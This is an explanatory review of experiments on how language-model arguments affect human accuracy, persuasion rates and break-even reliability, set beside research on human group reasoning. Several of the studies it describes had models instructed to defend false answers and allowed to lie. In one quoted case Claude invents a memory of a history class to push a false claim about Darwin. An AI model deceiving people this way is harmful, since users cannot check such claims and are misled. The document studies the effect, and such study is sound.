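# Do machine arguments make people reason more accurately, and when do they persuade without being right?

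## What would it mean for a machine's argument to improve an answer?

People increasingly put questions to conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, which usually give reasons along with an answer. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to measure how those reasons affect readers. Many of their experiments use questions with a known correct answer, so that researchers can compare how often people answer correctly with and without help.

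In one such question, a person sits in a canoe floating in a swimming pool, with a rock beside them. They take the rock out of the canoe and put it into the pool. Does the pool's water level go up or down?

Someone might argue for "up" as follows. An object under water pushes water aside. The rock touched no water while it was in the canoe, but now it takes up room in the pool. The level must therefore rise, as it does when a stone drops into a glass of water.

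The argument for "down" is that the rock pushes aside more water in the canoe than on the bottom of the pool. A floating canoe pushes aside water weighing as much as the canoe and everything in it. Suppose the rock weighs 10 kilograms and has a volume of 4 litres. A litre of water weighs a kilogram, so the rock in the canoe makes the hull push aside an extra 10 litres. On the bottom, the rock pushes aside only its own volume, 4 litres. Moving it from the canoe to the bottom therefore reduces the water pushed aside by 6 litres, and the level falls.

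The correct answer is "down." The argument for "up" starts from a true principle and a familiar example, but it fails because it leaves out the canoe, which rises once the rock is gone. That omission is easy to miss. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), only 19% of undergraduates answered the question correctly.

Suppose a machine gives someone the argument for "down" and the person answers "down". They may have followed the point about weight and volume, deferred to the machine, or believed "down" all along. An argument improves an answer only if the person would have been wrong without it and is right with it. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the argument, so they have to compare groups of people, or compare each person's answers before and after hearing it.

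A *reasoning item* is a question, like the canoe puzzle, with a known correct answer that a person can reach by thinking. The *persuader* is the person or machine that argues for an answer, and the *assigned side* is the answer the experimenter tells the persuader to defend, whether or not it is correct. In recent experiments the machine is usually a large language model, which is an AI model that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text. Developers then refine the model by rewarding outputs that people prefer and, in fields such as mathematics, outputs that are correct (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

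### Four comparisons

*Accuracy* is the share of items a person answers correctly. To measure how a machine's argument affects accuracy, researchers need to test people in four situations.

| What the person gets | In the canoe example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning alone) | The question | How accurate people are without help |
| A bare answer | "Down", with no reasons | How far people defer to a source |
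| An arbitrary argument | A case for "up" or "down", as a coin toss decides | What arguing does when the choice of side carries no information about the truth |
| A correct argument | The case from weight and volume | What sound reasons add, once set against the bare answer "down" |

No single comparison is enough to show that a machine's argument improved an answer. If people who read correct arguments are more accurate than people who reason alone, consulting the machine has helped them, but people who copied its answers would show the same gain. To check for copying, a study can show another group only the machine's answer, which some studies call a hint. If the answer alone raises accuracy as much as the answer with reasons, the reasons have added nothing to the score.

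A harder test is to have the machine argue for a randomly chosen side. The choice of side then gives people no information about the right answer, so if they become more accurate after hearing the arguments, they must be telling better arguments from worse ones. If they become less accurate, the arguments are changing their answers, but people are failing to make that distinction.

The table also doesn't show whether an argument for the correct answer was itself correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, describes work by Morrison and colleagues on cases where a system's recommendation is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. Jones and colleagues came across an example. For one of their items, people had to imagine Earth shrunk to the size of a billiard ball and decide which had the smoother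 surface. While defending the correct answer, a language model repeatedly got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong, in one case giving about 0.15 millimetres instead of about 0.04. Someone convinced by such an argument would end up with the correct answer and a false belief about Everest, but a measure of accuracy would count only the answer.

### When persuasion is only agreement

The *persuasion rate* is the share of cases in which the person ends up choosing the persuader's answer. Jones and colleagues call it persuader success, and others call it compliance. It is simple to compute but easy to mistake for the effect of the argument, because many people would have chosen the persuader's answer anyway.

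In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some people took the quiz alone and got 70.2% of the questions right. Others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that was randomly assigned to defend the right or the wrong answer on each question.

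If a persuader with no influence at all were added to this quiz, about 70% of people would choose its side when it defended true answers, and about 30% when it defended false ones. Both figures would come entirely from what people already thought, but the 70% could be mistaken for successful persuasion, and the 40-point gap for evidence that true answers are easier to defend. This is why Liu and colleagues needed the group who worked alone.

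*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two methods to measure how much advice actually changes people's answers. Where researchers have recorded a person's first answer, they can look only at cases in which it differed from the machine's and count how often the person switched to the machine's answer. Otherwise, they can use a separate group without AI to estimate the room for change. If 70% of people working alone choose the correct answer and 85% of those with advice do, the advice has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points available, an acceptance rate of one half. The raw persuasion rate of 85% would considerably overstate the advice's influence.

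The same difficulty affects *reliance*, the extent to which a person follows the machine's advice. Reliance is separate from trust, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, so a person can distrust an adviser and still follow it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the machine's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the machine's answer. Someone who initially agrees with the machine on seven of ten items, then switches to its answer on one of the other three, has an agreement fraction of 80% and a switch fraction of 33%.

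We can learn about reliance only from the cases where people switch their answers. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when someone's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on the machine or on their own judgement. This is why 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for an answer before showing any advice. Asking first probably has a drawback, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it harder than someone who goes to the machine first, as people often do in daily life.

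### A model experiment

The experiments of Jones and colleagues combine most of these elements. The team wrote 30 two-choice items: 15 about physics, 6 about probability, 4 about logic and 5 about general facts. In one logic item, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the person has to say whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. The factual items are only loosely reasoning items, since nobody can work out by thinking alone whether lightning or plane crashes kill more people each year. The team wanted questions that people find hard and feel unsure about. In a trial run, 90 students averaged 47% accuracy, about what guessing would give.

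In the first experiment, 123 psychology students chose an answer to each of the thirty items without using outside sources and marked their confidence on a slider from 0% to 100%. The researchers then picked five items for each student. Four were items the student had answered most confidently, two right and two wrong. The fifth was an item the student felt least sure about, and the researchers chose at random whether to take it from the student's right or wrong answers.

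The student then discussed each of the five items in a text chat of up to five minutes with "an advisor", which was in fact GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers warned students that the advisor might not always be correct, but did not mention that it had an assigned side. They instructed the model to win the student over to that side, allowed it to lie, and forbade it to change its position. After each conversation the student gave a revised answer, a new confidence rating and a reason, and then learned the correct answer.

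The adviser defended the true answer in all four opening conversations for some students, in two for others, and in none for the rest. On the items chosen for these conversations, each student had initially given two right answers and two wrong ones. An adviser that was always truthful and one that was always false would therefore each agree with the student twice, so students could not tell them apart by how often the adviser agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the student's initial answer.

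The researchers recorded whether the student adopted the adviser's answer and how far the student's confidence moved. They measured confidence on a scale from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the adviser's answer) and halved the change. For example, a student who begins 20% confident in "up" and ends 60% confident in the adviser's answer, "down", moves 80 points, from −20 to +60, which counts as a shift of 40 points.

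Some students would have changed a shaky answer with no adviser present. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues compared the persuasion rate on the fifth item with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

Here c is the student's initial confidence, from 0 to 1. One way to read the formula is that the student keeps the answer with probability c and otherwise tosses a coin, which lands on the other option half the time. For a student who was 20% confident, the baseline is (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4, so an adviser who wins over 40% of such students has done no better than chance. For a student who was 95% confident, the baseline is only 2.5%. In the first experiment, where the fifth item was one the student was unsure about, the baseline averaged 40%.

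The formula is an assumption that none of the team's four experiments tested, because none had a group who answered the same items twice with no advice in between. A student who marks 20% on a slider may change their mind more or less often than the formula predicts.

The later experiments varied the design. In the second, the researchers no longer told students the correct answer after each conversation. In the third, they added a bare answer, which was a single line stating which option was correct. They also chose the fifth item from the correct answers that students held most confidently, so the adviser's final argument was always for a false answer. In the fourth, some participants talked to another participant instead of a machine, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5.

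### Truth advantage and accuracy

A machine can persuade people without making their answers more accurate. The *truth advantage* is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true answer than for a false one, other things equal. If a machine persuades 60% of the people it tries to correct and 40% of those it tries to mislead, its truth advantage is 20 percentage points.

Such an advantage does not guarantee that listeners gain. Suppose that a coin toss picks the machine's side, and that people who hear their own answer defended keep it. Let a be the share of people who were right at first, s the chance that a wrong person switches after an argument for the truth, and t the chance that a right person switches after an argument for the falsehood. Then

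change in accuracy = ½ × [(1 − a) × s − a × t]

If a = 0.7, close to the accuracy of the people who worked alone in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, and the 60% and 40% stay the same, the change is ½ × (0.18 − 0.28), a loss of 5 points. Accuracy falls even though the machine argues better for the truth, because there are more right people to mislead than wrong people to correct. If half the people are right at first, the same machine produces a gain of 5 points. The effect of a given truth advantage on accuracy therefore depends on how well people do alone.

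The phrase "other things equal" also covers reputation. A machine that has argued for the truth four times in a row may persuade the fifth time because of its record. In their first, second and fourth experiments, Jones and colleagues randomly chose whether the last argument was for the truth, so that this did not depend on the adviser's history.

### Instructed falsehood and honest error

The machines in these experiments defended false answers because they were instructed to, which is presumably not the source of most false answers that people meet in ordinary use. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading output that a system presents as fact, and deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal. The model that argued for "up" as instructed was deceiving. A model that got the canoe puzzle wrong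 and explained its answer would be making an honest mistake, though its explanation might read much like the deceptive one.

A model told to defend a falsehood argues against the answer it would give if simply asked, whereas a model that makes a mistake argues for that answer. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of defending the truth from the effect of defending the model's own answer, because the model was doing both whenever it defended the truth. If models argue better for answers they would give anyway, an apparent advantage for true arguments could vanish when the model's own answer is wrong.

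Honest errors also occur on different questions from assigned falsehoods. An experimenter can assign a false answer to any question, including the sourdough puzzle, where simple arithmetic shows that day 5 is wrong. A model's own mistakes are concentrated in subjects where it is weak, and in some of those the listener won't be able to check the steps either.

A listener who catches the adviser in an honest mistake about buoyancy has reason to be cautious about what it says on physics, but one who learns that it was told to mislead has reason to doubt everything it says. Jones and colleagues therefore asked participants at the end how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer.

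It is unclear in which direction assigning sides distorts the results. Jones and colleagues suggest that persuaders might do better when they choose their own position or when their errors are inadvertent. If so, the experiments understate how persuasive ordinary mistakes are. But the experiments could also overstate it, because a model allowed to lie can pick whatever claim seems most likely to work, while a model that is merely mistaken has no reason to do that.

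## Do people recognise a correct argument when another person gives it?

Psychologists were studying how people respond to one another's arguments long before language models could produce arguments, and their results provide a benchmark for machine arguments. Much of this work uses the selection task, a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule to test is "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for all four?

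The correct answer is E and 7, but many people pick E and 4, or E alone. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. The E might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel, so both need checking. K is a consonant and 4 is even, so neither card can break the rule, whatever is on its back.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to individuals and small groups in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, reports that 10% to 20% of people solved it alone and 70% to 80% solved it after discussion.

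Some groups must have worked out the answer together. Majority voting could not have produced this gain, since most people start out wrong, and adopting the answer of a member who had already solved the task probably wasn't enough either. If 15% of people can solve it alone, a group of five has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of including at least one of them. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber describe groups reaching the answer by combining parts of the solution that different members have found.

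Most people expect discussion to help less than it does. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies in which people tried the selection task and estimated how well others would do. Even specialists underestimated the benefit of discussion.

### When the truth wins

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied which problems groups solve in this way. On some of them, a single member who understands the problem is enough for the whole group to adopt the right answer. Researchers call this pattern "truth wins". Laughlin and Ellis (1986) argued that it requires a demonstrable answer, which depends on four conditions:

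- The members agree on a system of ideas, such as arithmetic or logic, within which the question has an answer.
- They have enough information to reach that answer.
- Members who can't solve the problem themselves know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
- The member with the correct solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Whether listeners can recognise a correct solution depends on its *checkability*, or how easily they can verify the argument's steps without trusting its source. The selection task is highly checkable because someone who chose the 4 can consider both possibilities for the letter on its back and see that neither breaks the rule.

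### Arguments without confidence

People might also accept a correct answer because those who give it sound more confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this by removing the signs of confidence. They recorded people explaining their answers to three short mathematical puzzles and printed some of the explanations, none of which contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". Readers therefore had no tone of voice or facial expression to judge by.

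In one of the puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Students in Paris answered each puzzle, read one of the printed explanations, and could then change their answer.

The researchers also ran online experiments with a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is "yes", because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

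The table shows what happened when people read an argument against their own answer.

| Experiment | Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer | Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical puzzles | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Logic puzzle, one argument for each side | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Logic puzzle, five randomly chosen arguments for each side | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

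Overall, arguments for the truth succeeded in 43% of cases, and arguments for a falsehood never did. At these rates, arguing for a side chosen by coin toss would still raise accuracy. If half of the listeners were wrong at first, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.43, or about 11 percentage points.

The zeros need some caution, because with only 74 cases the true rate could be a few per cent. In the logic puzzle, the researchers also counted people as right only if they could justify their answer. This excluded lucky guessers, who have no reasoning to set against a false argument. Jones and colleagues used two-choice items on which students in the trial run did about as well as guessing, so many right answers were probably lucky and easier to overturn.

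People who were more confident in their wrong answer were no less likely to correct it. In the larger experiment with the logic puzzle, 42% of the more confident half switched to the right answer, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also checked whether people were responding to the argument's logic or just its wording. They changed the question to ask whether a married person was looking at *another married person*. This made "cannot be determined" the correct answer, and the old argument for "yes" no longer worked. Of 26 people who had answered correctly, only one switched after reading the old argument alongside one for the right answer.

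Face-to-face discussion had a larger effect than a single printed argument. Students in Switzerland tried the logic puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five, and accuracy rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in the analysis in which somebody had solved the puzzle alone adopted the right answer, although in four of them a member who had solved it was not the most confident. The researchers left out another group, which had rejected a member's correct answer, arguing that a widowed person might be neither married nor unmarried.

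Many of these students seem to have understood the answer and not just copied it. Of the 55 whose groups got it right, 31 then solved two new puzzles by themselves. The correct answer to one of these was "cannot be determined", so repeating "yes" would not have worked.

### How correct answers spread

*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) tested whether people convinced by an argument can pass it on to others. Students in 12 classes, averaging 19 students each, worked alone on a puzzle for about five minutes. Half of the classes then discussed it with their neighbours, while the others could only look at their neighbours' answers. Correct answers spread quickly in the classes that held discussions, in one case starting from 3 students out of 24. Looking at neighbours' answers produced no faster improvement than working alone.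 In one class, nobody had the right answer when discussion began, and nobody found it.

Online, the researchers passed written arguments for the logic puzzle from person to person over eight generations. The final arguments were about as persuasive as the first, apparently because people rebuilt them from their own understanding. Some participants read only a fragment, such as a remark that the answer was true whatever Linda's marital status. Fragments convinced fewer people, but 18 of the 26 people they convinced then wrote out the full argument. Because the researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments at each step, the chains show that a good argument can survive retelling but don't test whether it would outcompete bad ones.

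Claidière and colleagues also separated the effect of an argument from the effect of its source. The table covers people who first gave the common wrong answer to the logic puzzle.

| What they saw | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the right answer | 0% |
| The same majority, with an argument for each side | 62% |
| 5 of 50 earlier participants gave the right answer, with an argument for each side | 47% |
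| The experimenters stated the right answer | 39% |
| The experimenters stated it and gave a correct argument | 78% |

An authority's answer alone changed some minds, but adding an argument doubled the effect. The argument also improved understanding. Of those who switched after getting it, 63% could fully justify the answer, compared with 32% of those who switched on authority alone. Surprisingly, 61% of people kept their answer after the experimenters told them the correct one. Participants received only 50 cents, and people with more at stake might well defer more.

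### The argumentative theory

Mercier and Sperber offer an explanation for these results in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). Their argumentative theory holds that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, and only secondarily for working things out alone. It predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce reasons but more demanding when they judge someone else's.

Laziness makes sense for speakers in conversation. They can open with a weak argument, see what the listener objects to, and improve it only where necessary. Listeners have more to lose from carelessness, because a bad argument may leave them with a false belief. Mercier concludes in a later review that reasoning produces better results when people disagree more, because they then put more of their effort into evaluating arguments.

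Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested the theory in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by having people unknowingly judge their own arguments. Participants answered five short logic problems and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. For one problem, the argument was really their own, and the researchers falsely told them they had originally given a different answer.

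About half of the participants later said they had noticed the switch. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. They rejected their arguments for invalid answers more often than their arguments for valid ones (66% compared with 41% in the first experiment, and 69% compared with 43% in the second).

The people who noticed the switch had done better on the problem, and the main analysis left them out. An article in Discover magazine, also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggests that some of the rest may not have been paying much attention.

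The design also makes the rejections hard to interpret. When people had originally been wrong, the researchers told them that they had chosen the valid answer. Rejecting the argument then meant keeping that answer, and people might have kept it because it looked right rather than because they had found a flaw in the argument. But seeing the problems again did not alone improve people's average score in the second experiment, where they saw every problem an extra time while writing their arguments.

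The results also show that careful evaluation has a drawback. Among people who had given a valid answer and did not notice the switch, more than 40% rejected their own argument for that answer a few minutes later.

### Where the truth does not win

Mercier co-authored all the experiments described here since Moshman and Geil's. Some other researchers have found that confidence matters more. Trouche, Sander and Mercier describe a 1997 study in which Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 did when it was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it.

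Trouche, Sander and Mercier found an exception among ten-year-olds solving puzzles in groups. In one puzzle, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10 because buying the stamp back for more than its last selling price feels like a loss. Only 8 of the 13 groups in which a member had the right answer adopted it, compared with 14 of 15 such groups on two other puzzles. The researchers suggest that children could show how to get €20 but could not explain what was wrong with €10, which made it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

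Discussion can make people less accurate when they lack the concepts they need. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave schoolchildren a problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation, and discussing it led them to give more wrong answers. The arguments for the wrong answer may well have been better, given what the children knew.

Other questions have answers that nobody in the group can prove correct. On questions of perception and general knowledge, Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that weighting each person's answer by their confidence could reproduce the result of a discussion. Problems that ask people to find a hidden rule from examples fall in between, because several rules may fit the same examples. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with four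 people working separately on such problems. The groups matched the best individual at rejecting rules that didn't fit the evidence, but only the second best at identifying the correct rule.

People can also learn a correct answer from others without argument. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions. Participants learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and to feedback from participants' winnings and losses.

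### What the theory predicts for a machine

Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's status affects how hard listeners try to understand an argument, but not what they conclude after a given amount of effort. A competent reader should find a mathematical proof as convincing from a dishonest person as from an honest one. If this extends to machines, a model that argues either side fluently should have a large truth advantage on checkable items, correcting many wrong answers and overturning few right ones that people can justify.

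The human experiments may make the second part of this prediction seem more certain than it is. Their false arguments came from ordinary people, who mostly repeated the intuitive mistake in a sentence or two. Anyone who had solved the puzzle had probably already considered that mistake. A language model can invent a less familiar argument and answer objections to it.

A machine assigned a side also behaves differently from a member of a group. Discussion improves reasoning when people disagree but have common incentives, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*. In groups that reach the correct answer, the members who are wrong eventually concede. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the model was instructed never to concede, so a student who was right could refuse to be persuaded but could not get the model to change its position.

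The theory also implies that people are easier to mislead when the machine agrees with them, because they examine an argument less carefully if they already accept its conclusion. A model that defends someone's wrong first answer could therefore make them more certain of it, even if the argument is poor. When listeners can't check the steps, the theory gives little reason to expect correct arguments to persuade them more than incorrect ones. People then tend to judge by how confident the speaker seems, and a language model can sound equally confident arguing either side.

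## Are people more accurate with a machine's arguments than alone?

People get more answers right when a language model argues for the correct answer, and fewer right when it argues for a wrong one. Both effects are large, so whether people become more accurate overall depends on how often the machine is right. In two sets of experiments where the machine was right about half the time, it slightly lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge quiz and slightly raised accuracy on reasoning puzzles.

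### A quiz with a persuader

Liu and colleagues ran their first study in February 2025 with 888 quiz takers in the United States. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 354 chatted with another person who could earn a bonus by persuading them. The persuaders defended randomly assigned answers. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

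People were 70.2% accurate when working alone, 82.4% when Claude defended the right answer, and 55.1% when it defended the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, to 78.0% when they defended the right answer and 62.4% when they defended the wrong one.

A second study used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced some of the questions with ones about personal finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek defended the right answer and 57.8% when it defended the wrong one.

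In the first study, Claude's persuasion rate for true answers was 88.6%, about 6 points higher than accuracy. On a two-choice question the two should be equal, because agreeing with a persuader who defends the right answer is the same as being right. The difference comes from forecasting questions, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks' time, which made up about a third of the quiz.

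Nobody knew the answers to the forecasting questions yet, so the researchers gave persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks and treated it as the true side. They later scored accuracy against what happened. The trend had been right on only 14 of the 18 questions, so a quiz taker could agree with a "truthful" Claude and still be wrong. Without the forecasting questions, the persuasion rate was 94.0% for true answers and 40.0% for false ones. Compared with the solo group, accuracy was about 14 points higher with true arguments and about 19 points lower with false ones.

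Few of the quiz questions test reasoning. One is about the capital of Vanuatu, and another is about whether Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on the Beagle. When Claude had to argue that he didn't, it told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour and said it remembered studying this in a history of science class. The rules banned web searches, so the quiz taker couldn't check. The study mostly shows how people respond to factual claims they can't verify.

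People in the solo group could also move on after 20 seconds, while those with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question. If extra time helps, people working alone for two minutes would have scored higher. The gain from correct arguments would then be smaller than reported, and the loss from false ones would be larger.

### Puzzles with an optional assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that people can work out for themselves. The puzzles came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, as in the bat and the ball.

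In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's model GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could use the chat as much as they liked or not at all.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when its instructions called for the correct answer, a gain of about 25 points. They got 31.5% right when its instructions called for the wrong answer, a loss of about 14 points, which the researchers round to 15.

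These figures cover every puzzle for which the assistant was available, but participants opened the chat on only a little over half of them. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents the figures as the effect of consulting the AI, which understates that effect. If an unopened chat window makes no difference to accuracy, the whole change comes from the puzzles on which people opened it. Dividing each change by the share of puzzles on which they did so gives a gain of about 46 points from consulting a correct assistant and a loss of about 27 points from consulting a wrong one.

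That loss is compatible with the experiments by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in which nobody who had solved a puzzle gave up the right answer after reading an argument for the wrong one. Those participants had answered before they read the argument. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before doing any thinking, and some who could have solved a puzzle probably never tried.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across their three experiments, when the assistant was wrong, people who consulted it gave its answer 73% of the time, rejected it and got the puzzle right 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. These figures don't show how much scrutiny people applied, because someone could read a wrong explanation carefully and still find it convincing.

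### When a coin toss picks the side

In both sets of experiments, the machine was randomly assigned to argue for a true or a false answer. Averaging people's accuracy in the two cases therefore gives their accuracy when the machine's side is chosen without regard to the truth.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with arbitrary arguments | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 70.2% | 68.8% | −1.4 |
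| Human, quiz | 70.2% | 70.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3, quiz | 75.3% | 70.7% | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o, puzzles | 45.8% | 51.3% | +5.5 |

A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that the loss with Claude could easily be due to chance, but the loss with DeepSeek probably isn't. Accuracy on the puzzles also rose in Shaw and Nave's later experiments, where each participant solved one puzzle without the assistant for comparison. In the second experiment, it rose from 46.9% to 51.9% among people with no time limit, and from 32.6% to 38.9% among people with 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, it rose by about 3 points.

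People can gain from arguments for arbitrarily chosen answers without being able to tell good arguments from bad. Someone who copied a coin-tossing machine on every puzzle would get 50% right, more than the 45.8% that people got right alone. Participants may also have opened the chat mainly when they were stuck, and a wrong answer from the machine doesn't lower the accuracy of someone who would have been wrong anyway.

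On the quiz, by contrast, copying Claude every time would have cut accuracy from 70% to 50%. Quiz takers lost only a point or two, so they must have rejected many false arguments. Some may have noticed that the argument was wrong, while others already knew the answer.

Whether arbitrary arguments help or harm also depends on how easy the questions are. Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 12 questions that more than 90% of the solo group had answered correctly. On the remaining questions, Claude's true arguments raised accuracy by 15.3 points and its false ones lowered it by 10.9, so arbitrary arguments raised accuracy by about 2 points on average.

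Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Average confidence was 66.5% among quiz takers working alone and 78.9% among those with Claude. On the puzzles, it was 65.3% for people working alone and 77.0% for those with GPT-4o. Both differences were about 12 points, although the machines argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

### How often does the machine have to be right?

*Break-even reliability* is the share of correct arguments a machine must give for its listeners to be as accurate as people working alone. Let G be the gain in accuracy when the machine argues for the right answer, L the loss when it argues for a wrong one, and p the share of its arguments that are for the right answer. Then

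change in accuracy = p × G − (1 − p) × L

The change is zero when

p = L / (G + L)

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | G | L | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 70.2% | 12.2 | 15.1 | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3, quiz | 75.3% | 8.3 | 17.5 | 68% |
| GPT-4o, puzzles | 45.8% | 25.2 | 14.3 | 36% |

With Shaw and Nave's rounded figures of 25 and 15 points, the result for GPT-4o is 38%.

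Break-even reliability rises with solo accuracy, because when more people are right alone, the machine can correct fewer and mislead more. In the first section's formula, G = (1 − a) × s and L = a × t, where a is solo accuracy, s is the share of wrong people the machine corrects, and t is the share of right people it misleads. When s and t are equal, break-even reliability equals a, so the machine must be as accurate as people are alone to break even.

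In all three cases in the table, break-even reliability is lower than solo accuracy, so a machine that is somewhat less accurate than its listeners can still help them. Claude's true arguments corrected a net 41% of people who would have been wrong, while its false ones misled only 22% of those who would have been right.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows how solo accuracy affects break-even reliability. Participants who were paid for correct answers and given feedback after each puzzle got 64.2% right alone, while the others got 42.4%. Break-even reliability was about 53% with payment and feedback and 31% without. The difference came almost entirely from solo accuracy, because s was about 46% and t about 28% in both groups. These are rough estimates, since each person solved only one puzzle alone.

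Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a good AI system helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. In the formula, L is zero for such a system, so people would benefit from it no matter how rarely it was right.

The calculation assumes that people rely on the machine to the same extent however often it is right. Someone used to a machine that is right 95% of the time may follow it more readily than these participants did, which would increase both G and L. Jones and colleagues tested advisers that were at first right always, half the time or never. They found that reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. The assumption is therefore more plausible when people never learn the correct answers.

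The calculation also assumes that the machine is as likely to be wrong on easy questions as on hard ones. Suppose a false argument misleads 22% of the people who would otherwise be right. Accuracy then falls by about 9 points on a question that 40% of people can answer alone, but by about 20 points on one that 90% can answer. A machine that is wrong mainly on hard questions therefore lowers accuracy less with each error, but it also gives less help where people need it most.

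### Machines that make their own mistakes

*Beyond AI advice* analysed ten data sets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfake videos. The AI systems were right 77% of the time, and nobody had instructed them to make errors, so their errors fell where the systems were weak. The results imply that the advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong. At those rates, advice improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than 49% of the time, and people with advice were about 3 points more accurate. The AI gave no reasons in these comparisons, so they don't show how its arguments would have affected accuracy.

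A more direct test of break-even reliability would give different groups machines that are right 40%, 50%, 60% of the time, and so on. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, come fairly close by comparing two models of different ability. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

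Working alone, people got 55.5% of questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. Conversations with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and conversations with Llama raised it by 16. Although the models' own scores were 32 points apart, the scores of people using them were only about 6 points apart. People always answered the solo questions before the conversations, but an analysis that allowed for learning and fatigue gave similar results.

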